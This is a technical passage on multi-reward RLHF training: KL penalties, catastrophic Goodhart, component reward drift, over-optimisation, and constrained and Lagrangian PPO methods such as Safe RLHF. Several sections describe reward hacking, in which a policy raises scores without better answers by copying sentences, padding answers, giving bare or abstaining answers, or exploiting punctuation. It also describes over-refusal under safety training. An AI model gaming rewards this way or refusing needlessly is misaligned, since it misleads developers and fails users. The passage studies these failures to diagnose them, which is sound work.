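Much of the recent work on reasoning drops the penalty. Yu, Zhang and colleagues did so in DAPO (2025), a variant of GRPO, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. The penalty also has less to guard against in such training, because the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known solution and makes few mistakes. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a lower $\beta$ led to higher scores in mathematics in both of their stable set-ups.

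Large training systems often generate answers with a copy of the policy that is several updates old, because this keeps the hardware busy. When Shah and colleagues trained this way, a small penalty of 0.005 stabilized some runs that were unstable without one, provided the penalty used one of the two combinations that had worked before. They note that regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy can close the gap.

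The case for dropping the penalty is much weaker for factuality, relevance and completeness. The scores come from learned models that are right 70% to 78% of the time, so a policy trained without the penalty would have many mistakes to exploit. Wu and colleagues also included the penalty to keep the text fluent, and none of the three rewards does that well. Even the relevance model, which is meant to catch incoherence, was trained on few examples of it. In effect, the penalty acts as a fourth component that rewards fluency. The lowest $\beta$ in their search was 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without the penalty.

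### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a strict KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. They study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. If the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference model below the limit.

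Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost always and gives an answer with an extreme score once in a while. Suppose it gives answers that score above $t$ with probability $1/t$. This adds at least about 1 to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The divergence it costs depends on how rare these answers were before:

| Probability of a score above $t$ under the reference model | Divergence at $t=100$ | Divergence at $t=10{,}000$ |
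|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty vanishes as $t$ grows, and no fixed $\beta$ makes it outweigh the policy's gain in reward. If the extreme scores are due to errors and true quality is light-tailed, the answers are on average no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They suspect that aiming for a fixed divergence, as an adaptive $\beta$ does, wouldn't help. A policy that already gets a very high reward from rare extreme answers could raise its reward more by making those answers more extreme than by improving the ordinary ones.

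The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and other policies with equally high rewards may be much better. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises the true quality without limit. They doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. They think dependence between the two is the likely reason that training too long on a learned reward made answers worse in earlier experiments.

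They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer extremes.

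When several rewards are added up, a single heavy-tailed one makes the sum heavy-tailed if the others are bounded, even if its weight is small. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, relevance and factuality are bounded because each segment scores +1 or −1 and an answer has at most 200 tokens. Completeness is the only one of the three rewards without a built-in limit. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding a reward removes the problem but can do harm where extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading program. Completeness has no such extremes, because its reward model learned from differences in recall, which always lies between 0 and 1. A developer could therefore cap the model's output at a high level and lose little.

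## Why do the component rewards move at different rates?

During training, Wu and colleagues scored the policy's answers to the development questions and plotted each of the three rewards against training steps. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell at first and then rose. We can call this movement of one reward's average at its own rate and in its own direction component drift.

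The plot doesn't show how large the movements are, because Wu and colleagues z-normalised each curve by subtracting its mean over the run and dividing by its standard deviation. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 can therefore look as tall as a rise from 0.50 to 0.90. On the test questions, relevance began and ended at 0.513, while factuality and completeness improved. The plot doesn't show whether relevance peaked at 0.52 or at 0.62 in between.

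If each step used 32 answers on each of the two GPUs, the 80,000 sampled answers make about 1,250 steps, and relevance changed direction a fifth of the way through the run. Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 100 steps and then changed it linearly, which normally means lowering it to zero by the end. Every curve flattens under such a schedule, so flat curves alone would not show that the three rewards reach an equilibrium in later steps, as the paper says they do.

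### How one reward moves another

Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the average of component reward $i$ over the policy's answers. Its gradient $g_i=\nabla_\theta J_i$ is the direction in which to change the parameters so that this component rises fastest. With plain gradient ascent and a learning rate $\alpha$, one training step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\Big(\sum_j w_j\,g_j-\beta\,g_{\text{KL}}\Big),$$

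where $g_{\text{KL}}$ is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. For a small step, the change in component $i$ is the inner product of its own gradient with that step:

$$\Delta J_i\approx\alpha\Big(\sum_j w_j\,g_i^{\top}g_j-\beta\,g_i^{\top}g_{\text{KL}}\Big).$$

The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if a step that raises one component reward also raises the other, and negative if the step lowers the other.

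The sum includes the component's own term, $w_i\|g_i\|^2$, which is never negative. The terms from other components can be negative and can outweigh it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, leave out the KL penalty and derive the condition for a component to fall despite its positive weight:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,g_i^{\top}g_j<-\,w_i\|g_i\|^2 .$$

If a component's gradient shrinks to half its length, its own contribution to the change in its reward falls to a quarter, but the other components' contributions fall only to half. A component's gradient shrinks once it has made its easy gains, so the other components can then lower its reward more easily.

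A model with only two parameters can reproduce the shapes of all three curves. Suppose that raising the first parameter makes the policy cut background, and raising the second makes it follow the passages more closely. This example uses Wu and colleagues' weights (0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness), with invented gradients and no KL term. The gradient for completeness is (−2, 1) throughout.

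| Stage | Relevance gradient | Factuality gradient | Combined step | Change in relevance | Change in factuality | Change in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.9, 1.3) | +4.5 | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Middle | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.3) | 0 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Late | (2, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 1.3) | −1.0 | +3.1 | +2.3 |

Early on, completeness changes by +1.5 per unit of learning rate from its own reward, +1.0 from factuality and −3.0 from relevance, so it falls. Once the policy has cut the most obvious padding, the relevance gradient is smaller and completeness recovers, although the reward weights haven't changed. In the middle stage, relevance stops rising even though its gradient isn't zero, because the relevance and completeness gradients cancel on the first parameter.

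Relevance falls in the last stage because the factuality gradient now points towards longer answers. Something similar could happen with the real rewards. At the start, about 75% of the policy's sentences passed the factuality model, so an additional sentence earned $0.5\times(0.75-0.25)=0.25$ on average. At 82%, it earns 0.32. As the policy becomes more accurate, the average factuality reward for another sentence rises, while the penalty for an irrelevant one stays the same. This is only a possible explanation for the curves, and testing it would require the gradients, or at least the average answer length at each step.

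The KL term has no effect at the first step, because the policy and the reference model are still identical and the divergence is at its minimum. Later it opposes whatever has moved the policy furthest from the reference model, so if one component reward caused most of that movement, the KL term slows that component most.

### What Adam and clipping change

Wu and colleagues used Adam rather than plain gradient ascent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Parameters with small gradients therefore move almost as far as those with large ones. On the first step, every parameter moves up or down by about the same amount.

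Adam can change which components fall. If the early relevance gradient in the example were (4, 0), the combined gradient would be (0.6, 1.3), and plain ascent would raise completeness by 0.1. But Adam's first step would go in the direction (1, 1) and lower completeness by 1. Adam's running average also includes old gradients, so a component can keep moving for several steps after its gradient has changed direction.

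Adam also nearly cancels the overall scale of the rewards. Doubling all the reward weights and $\beta$ leaves its steps almost unchanged, so how fast a component reward moves depends on its share of the combined gradient.

When PPO uses a single advantage that combines all the rewards, clipping a token removes it from the gradient for every component, including any that would have improved if the token's probability had moved further. Many implementations also clip the norm of the whole gradient. This preserves the gradient's direction, but when one component produces a sudden large gradient, clipping also shrinks the contributions of the others.

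Wang, Chen and colleagues state that their condition holds only for the first update on a fixed batch, before clipping and without Adam's rescaling. It concerns the objective computed on that batch, so the average reward on new answers may move differently.

### Difficulty and saturation

A reward can only teach the policy something if the sampled answers differ in that reward. The gradient is

$$g_i=\mathbb E\big[(R_i-\bar R_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

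where $\bar R_i$ is the average score for the prompt. If all answers to a prompt get the same score, the bracket is zero for each of them, and so is their contribution to the gradient.

If the policy gets a choice right with probability $p$, and the only parameter is the log-odds of getting it right, then the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. In the earlier example for the KL penalty, the reference model made a clause relevant 50% of the time, for a reward of 0.6, and got a date right 2% of the time, for a reward of 1.0. The gradients of these two probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.02. The step in the log-odds is proportional to the reward times the gradient, and the resulting change in $p$ is roughly the step times the gradient again. The chance of a relevant clause therefore rises about a hundred times as fast at first as the chance of a right date, even though the date earns the larger reward.

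At $p=0.98$ the gradient is again only 0.02. A reward that the policy has mastered and one that it can hardly ever earn therefore produce the same weak signal, and only the average score tells them apart. Wang, Chen and colleagues measure this with a saturation ratio,

$$s_i=\frac{\text{average score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}.$$

For the relevance and factuality rewards, which are +1 or −1, the saturation ratio is the share of accepted segments. Completeness has no upper limit, so it has no saturation ratio. Relevance stalled with about half of its range left. The policy trained without the factuality reward reached 0.716 on the development questions, so the model was able to score higher. Conflict with the other rewards is therefore a better explanation for the stall than saturation or difficulty.

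*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) reports that objectives in mathematical reasoning differ in how hard they are to learn, and that those that saturate early stay flat for the rest of training. A component's highest possible score isn't always attainable, so a better upper reference is the score of a policy trained on that component alone.

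### Spread and density

Rewards with a wider spread have more influence on the sum than their weights alone would give them. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a text-to-speech system on speaker similarity, intelligibility and sound quality, and logged the standard deviation of each reward within every batch. The standard deviations differed, so the rewards would not have contributed in proportion to their weights. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation corrected this. The same division can help diagnose other systems: if a component improves faster after rescaling, its small spread was at least partly why it was slow.

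A wide spread can also be noise. Wang, Chen and colleagues set the length reward to zero for 10% or 30% of responses, chosen by a fixed scrambling of the text. This can increase the reward's variance and makes the reward look further from saturation, but it gives the policy no information about how long its answers should be.

How often a reward is given also affects how quickly it changes during training, because frequent rewards add up to a larger total and arrive sooner after early tokens. Splitting the same total into more frequent rewards, roughly as in the detoxification experiment, isolates the effect of timing.

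### Conflict and imbalance

One can measure conflict directly by computing each component's gradient on the same batch and taking the inner products. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), which studies training on several tasks, measures practical interference by the inner product. It treats the cosine, the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, as a measure of direction alone.

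Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORPG* that gradient lengths matter even when the gradients don't conflict. Take the gradients (10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with equal weights. Their cosine is 0.6, so they broadly agree, but their sum is (10.6, 0.8), which points almost exactly along the longer gradient. For a step of fixed length, the component with the shorter gradient rises only 66% as much as it would if training followed its gradient alone, and a log of cosines would not show this.

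The correlation between two components' advantages can approximate the cosine between their gradients, and it takes less compute because it doesn't need separate gradients. Each component's gradient is the sum of the sampled answers' gradients, each multiplied by that answer's advantage for the component. If the gradients of different answers were equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine would equal the correlation. Answers to the same question have much in common, so their gradients aren't at right angles. But *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* argues that in GRPO the direction they share cancels out, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The correlation should therefore be a reasonable first check where each answer has one advantage per component, but it is less suitable for rewards on individual sentences.

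### Length and correctness in mathematical reasoning

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published curves for two rewards that differ more clearly in difficulty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with 16 answers per question. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They compared GRPO on the summed rewards with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them.

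With both methods, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered. The length reward had plenty of room to rise because, before training, the model exceeded the limit in 35% of its responses on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and in 92% on the harder AIME problems. The model can shorten its response to any question, but to get more answers right it has to solve problems it used to fail. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, only their length rewards can differ.

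The dip suggests that the two rewards conflict, since a model that stops reasoning sooner will lose some correct answers. In a further run, Liu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the length reward only for correct answers. Correctness decreased only slightly at the start and then gradually recovered, which supports this explanation. Wang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar sequence with a different length reward. Under GDPO, their 7-billion-parameter model made substantial gains in correctness only after the length reward was close to its maximum.

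After about 400 steps, correctness began to decline under GRPO but kept improving under GDPO. The average length reward stayed nearly perfect with both methods, but under GRPO the longest response in each batch grew sharply. The average can stay high when this happens because, in a batch of 512 questions with 16 answers each, 40 overlong responses lower it by only half a percentage point.

GRPO can give the same advantage to answers with different combinations of rewards, and Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to this inaccuracy. The curves alone don't establish this cause, because GDPO also normalises the advantages over the whole batch. Training occasionally failed to converge when they removed that step, so it may account for some of the difference in stability.

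GRPO's normalisation also affects the rates, because it divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward within each group. If only one component varies in a group, its weight scales the reward differences and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels. Suppose all 16 answers are correct and one is too long. The long one gets an advantage of −3.9 and each of the others +0.26, whatever the weight on length. A nearly saturated reward can therefore keep a strong influence under GRPO, whereas in PPO without this division its signal shrinks with its weight and spread.

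Differences in reward scale may also explain a result from tool calling, where Liu and colleagues trained a model with a format reward between 0 and 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, correctness still rose, but the format reward didn't improve in any of five runs. Without the division, groups of responses that differ only in format produce much smaller advantages than groups that differ in correctness. The format reward looks easier to learn, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which reward rises first.

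### What to log for each component

The most useful curves plot each reward in raw units on a fixed set of questions. For each component, a developer should record the average score per segment, the total per answer and the number of segments, since the total can rise just because answers get longer. The standard deviation of scores among answers to the same question shows how much the model can learn from that component, and the lowest few scores reveal failures that don't show up in the average. Answer length, KL divergence and the share of clipped tokens should be plotted on the same time axis. If the model has separate value heads, the prediction error for each component is also worth recording.

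Gradients take more computation to record, because each component needs its own advantages and its own backward pass through the network. Three rewards and the KL term give four gradient lengths and six inner products. Fang and colleagues compute such quantities for two rewards at every update because their method uses them to construct the step. For monitoring, measuring every 50 steps or so would probably be enough.

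| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low average, almost no spread among answers to a question | The reward is too hard for the policy | Sample many more answers and see whether any score well |
| High average, little spread | Saturation | Compare with a policy trained on this reward alone |
| Middling average, wide spread, no progress | Conflict or a noisy score | Compute the inner products; rescore lightly reworded answers |
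| Two components move in opposite directions as length changes | Conflict over length | Compare their scores among answers of similar length |
| Total rises, score per segment stays flat | Longer answers | Plot the number of segments |
| Average nearly full, worst cases getting worse | Rare failures | Read the extreme answers |
| All components slow down together | Learning-rate schedule, KL penalty or clipping | Continue briefly with a constant learning rate |

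When the log shows signs of conflict between rewards, the developer can test for it by briefly running two copies of the model with different reward weights. Both copies start with the same policy, value model and Adam running averages, saved when one reward stops rising, for example relevance at step 250. One copy continues with the original weights, and the other with the suspected competing reward's weight set to zero. If relevance keeps rising only in the second copy, the competing reward was limiting it. The test needs several random seeds because the difference after a few dozen steps may be no larger than the noise between runs.

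## When does a rising score stop meaning a better answer?

Over-optimisation occurs when a learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. Developers can't detect this from the reward curves in a training log, because those curves come from the reward models themselves. They need a second, more trustworthy measure, but human ratings are too expensive to collect throughout a run.

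In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human raters by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the answers with both kinds of model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

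Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, so a policy loses its whole gain at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

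Quality falls as the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors get worse in the region that the policy moves into. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Each additional point of proxy score then brings 0.75 points of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but still rises.

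Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found errors of this kind. They divided a policy's answers into familiar ones, in which every token was plausible given the proxy reward model's training data, and unfamiliar ones, in which at least one token was not. They then paired each answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and a gold model ranked the two answers the same way. The rankings agreed for 75.91% of the familiar answers but only 58.10% of the unfamiliar ones, and the share of unfamiliar answers grew during training.

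According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same decline affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Training on a flawed proxy can make answer quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It gives the example of a proxy that adds a constant to the true reward. This proxy scores every answer wrongly but does no harm because it ranks the answers correctly.

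Papers also differ in how they use the terms "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "over-optimisation" only for the stage at which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes over-optimisation from reward hacking, which it defines as earning reward in any way the developer wouldn't endorse. A policy can therefore hack a reward before its answers get measurably worse.

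### Why the components turn at different times

Wu and colleagues' three reward models have different inputs, training data and error rates, so the score above which further gains no longer mean better answers is probably different for each. The rewards also rise at different speeds. The relevance reward peaked after about 250 steps, while the factuality reward was still rising, so no single stopping time would have suited both. The best weights depend on the length of the run, because longer training can push a reward past the point where a higher score means a better answer.

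A weighted sum can also fail when its components are accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a sum of rewards for correctness, grounding in sources, cost and avoiding redundancy. The last three rewards improved while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the training score looked healthy throughout. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to fixed weights, which can steer training towards rewards that are easier to earn or more frequent, even if every reward is valid. Over-optimisation of a single component comes from errors in its score, but this failure doesn't, so a better reward model wouldn't prevent it.

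### How a policy can raise each score without better answers

The factuality model often misjudges heavy rephrasing, so a policy can score well by copying sentences from the passages, even when those sentences don't answer the question. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a similar case from automatic prompt editing. One edit raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to mimic the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

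When the factuality score is an average over sentences, a model can score well by saying little, because one safe sentence scores as well as five. A binary reward that fails an answer for any false claim favours short answers even more. Wu and colleagues instead sum the sentence scores, adding 0.5 for each sentence that passes the check, so a model loses reward by saying little. The formula $F/(T+1)$ from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also reduces the incentive to be brief, because an answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5 and an answer consisting of nine scores 0.9.

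An abstention, such as "The passages do not say", may pass a factuality check because it contains little to contradict. The documented cases of responses scoring well without helping the user come from safety training. *Safe RLHF* notes that a model can be harmless by refusing to answer, which in extreme cases makes it useless. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, write that *Safe RLHF*'s method often produces harmless but unhelpful answers.

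A policy can raise its completeness score by writing more. When Wu and colleagues left out the relevance reward, the policy had by far the highest completeness score in that comparison but the lowest ROUGE. Of their published results, this is closest to the diverging curves in the scaling study, although ROUGE measures similarity to a reference answer and would fall for almost any answer that long. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes verbose, confident-sounding answers as a typical way to score well without being more helpful.

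A bare direct answer is the safest way to score well on relevance, whether or not it is true. The relevance model's input doesn't include the passages, so a wrong name or figure of the right kind can still count as relevant. The policy that gave the false one-sentence answer about the *Costa Concordia* was trained without the factuality reward and had the highest relevance score in that comparison. Punctuation can also raise the score. "Borden governed until July, Meighen took over" counts as two relevant sub-sentences and earns 0.6, but with "and" in place of the comma it earns only 0.3.

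Most of these shortcuts lower at least one of the other scores, which is a good reason to train on all three. But copying an on-topic sentence can raise all three. This is harmless if the sentence answers the question, but not if the answer requires combining facts from several passages.

### Finding the point of decline for each component

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, is the first to study over-optimisation with a composite reward. They trained GPT-2 to write the next turn in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the reply's wording matches the human reply, counting synonyms as matches. The other was 1 if the intent a classifier assigned to the model's reply, such as asking a question, matched that of the human reply, and 0 otherwise.

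The evaluation score averages three other measures of overlap with the human reply and three measures of diversity. The researchers chose these six because the resulting score fell when a policy trained too long on either reward. They did not intend the score to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for over-optimisation, but it can't show how common the problem is.

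Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against that reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak the "proxy point".

Proxy points found separately for each reward may not work together, because the rewards are correlated. Suppose that training on factuality alone gives the best answers when factuality is 0.85 and completeness is 0.10, and that training on completeness alone gives the best answers when completeness is 0.30 and factuality is 0.78. A policy that scored 0.85 on factuality and 0.30 on completeness would have a combination of scores that neither run reached, and it might have copied far too much to get there.

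Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. They ignored regions with little data and took the highest remaining point, which differed from the proxy points found for each reward separately. This point is a prediction from the fitted surface, and no run had reached it. The thresholds in their main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

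### From a limit to a changing weight

The next step is to train a policy that reaches these thresholds but doesn't go far beyond them. Let $J_0$ be the average of the main reward, $J_i$ the average of component $i$ and $c_i$ the lowest acceptable value of $J_i$. The Lagrangian method turns these requirements into a single objective,

$$L(\pi,\mu)=J_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\,\big(J_i(\pi)-c_i\big),\qquad \mu_i\ge0,$$

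where each $\mu_i$ is a multiplier that acts as the weight on component $i$. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. If a component is below its limit, the bracket is negative, so lowering $L$ means raising that component's multiplier. With PPO, each round has five steps:

1. Sample a batch of answers with the current policy.
2. Compute separate advantages for the main reward and for each limited component.
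3. Combine them as $\hat A_0+\sum_i\mu_i\hat A_i$ and update the policy with the clipped objective.
4. Measure each $J_i$ on the batch.
5. Replace $\mu_i$ with $\max\big(0,\ \mu_i+\eta(c_i-J_i)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose the main reward is factuality and completeness must average at least 0.10. Completeness currently averages 0.04, its multiplier is 0.30 and the step size is 0.5, so the new multiplier is $0.30+0.5\times(0.10-0.04)=0.33$. For a token with an advantage of −0.16 for factuality and +0.5 for completeness, this changes the combined advantage from −0.01 to +0.005, so PPO now makes the token more probable instead of less. If completeness later rises above 0.10, the multiplier falls again.

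A limit of 0.10 makes sense only on a scale with a fixed zero, which a reward learned from pairs of answers lacks. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that one can instead require a certain improvement over the reference model. Wu and colleagues' starting model averaged about −0.05 for completeness on the test questions, so the limit in the example amounts to an improvement of about 0.15 on those questions.

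To cap a component, the developer reverses the signs so that its advantage counts negatively once the component's average exceeds the cap. For an exact target, the multiplier can be positive or negative.

### How the constrained versions of PPO performed

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods. Two of the constrained methods use closeness to the starting model as the main reward, so the policy moves away from that model only as far as the thresholds require.

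| Method | What training maximises | Limit on METEOR and intent | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | weighted sum of both rewards, with a KL penalty | none | lower |
| PPO-SAT | closeness of both rewards to their thresholds | none | lower |
| All-PPO | weighted sum of both rewards | at most the threshold | lower, with unstable training |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | at least the threshold | second highest |
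| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | equal to the threshold | highest by a small margin |

Each method had five training runs with different seeds. The comparison was fair in computation, since the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT came from the best of ten runs and finding the thresholds also took ten. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its threshold. Once a component reaches its minimum, μ-PPO only removes that component's weight, so training on the other terms can still push its score up. In ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative and push the score back down, which may explain ξ-PPO's small lead.

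Lowering both thresholds by 10% made the evaluation score rise sooner but level off at a lower value, while raising both by 10% led to over-optimisation. The jointly estimated thresholds worked better than those estimated separately. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO with fixed weights.

Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, using repeated evaluations to guide the search. This produced strong results with much less total computation. They caution that few pairs of thresholds were attainable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

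All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality, and here that measure was a set of automatic metrics. The published replies suggest that a better score may mean little to a reader. In one conversation, a university has just rejected the speaker. The human reply expresses sympathy, while the ξ-PPO policy's reply is "What did you do?"

### A limit compared with a fixed weight

Training can use a fixed weight to set how much of one quality the policy may trade for another, or a limit to set the level a quality must reach. If the objective includes a KL penalty and training finds the exact optimum, any limit that a policy can satisfy with room to spare is equivalent to some fixed weight. The Lagrangian method then searches for that weight during training.

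A fixed weight keeps rewarding increases in a score after the score has stopped tracking quality, whereas the multiplier on a minimum score falls towards zero once the policy meets that minimum. A developer can also set a limit as an average per sentence, so that it doesn't become stricter or looser when answers contain more sentences. But the developer has to know where to set the limit, and Moskovitz and colleagues needed several runs to find out.

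Without a KL penalty, a fixed weight may not produce the desired result, whatever its value. Wachi and colleagues therefore warn against fixing the multiplier and call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one with helpfulness 1 and harm 1, the other with 0 for both, and the limit on average harm is 0.3. The best policy within that limit gives the first answer 30% of the time. But the policy that maximizes the weighted reward always gives the first answer if the weight on harm is below 1, and never gives it if the weight is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture scores the same, so training has no signal favoring the 30% mixture. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta=0.3$ solves this if the reference model finds both answers equally likely, since a weight of about 1.25 then gives exactly 30%.

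### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* applies the Lagrangian method to helpfulness and harm. Annotators rank pairs of answers separately on each, and they label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model, which scores harm, learns from both the harm rankings and the safety labels, so its score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. This gives the limit on harm a fixed zero point, which a score learned only from rankings lacks.

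*Safe RLHF* starts with the goal of maximising helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't readily guarantee this for all possible answers, so the paper limits the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb E[C]+d\le0$, where $C$ is the cost and a positive $d$ makes the limit stricter. After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B was more helpful and less harmful in human evaluations. The paper also reports a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than with a fixed weight between them.

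A limit on the average cost still allows individual answers to exceed it. With $d=0$, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9. Latham and Moharrami likewise state that their guarantees cover only the average over a known set of prompts, not individual prompts, individual answers or a different mix of prompts. In question answering, a policy that is very accurate on common topics could meet a factuality limit while being unreliable on rare ones.

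*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also criticises the cost model. Five answers to a prompt provide ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, so training on the rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In one of its examples, a harmless reply that suggested calling a locksmith received a cost of 0.80.

### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier keeps rising while the policy violates the limit. By the time the policy complies, the multiplier may be too high, so the policy overshoots. The multiplier then falls and the cycle starts again. Moskovitz and colleagues published an All-PPO run in which both the multipliers and the rewards swing widely. They note that averaging over several runs can hide these swings and that thresholds in the middle of a reward's range make them worse.

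Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the mechanism with a simple problem. In its most basic version, one update changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but simultaneous updates circle around it and slowly move away. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update and is 1.6 times as large after 100 updates.

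The standard guarantee for the Lagrangian method applies to the average of all the policies during training. Developers could use this average by choosing a saved policy at random for each prompt, but they normally deploy the last one. If training ends in the wrong part of a cycle, the last policy may violate a limit that the average satisfies.

### Attempts to do without the oscillation

Li and colleagues keep the multipliers but use the previous update to predict where the policy and the multipliers will be next, then update each against the predicted position of the other. In the $xy$ example with the same step size, the distance now shrinks by about 0.5% per update. They prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if the algorithm can choose any probability distribution over answers, and to a neighbourhood of the optimum if the policy is a neural network. The proof assumes bounded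 rewards, so Wu and colleagues' completeness score would need a cap.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty instead and maximises

$$J_R-\nu\max(J_C,0),$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness, $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\nu$ is a constant. Breaking the limit can't gain more reward than the full range of the reward scale, so the optimal policy can't exceed the limit by more than that range divided by $\nu$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, keeping the violation below 0.01 requires $\nu=100$.

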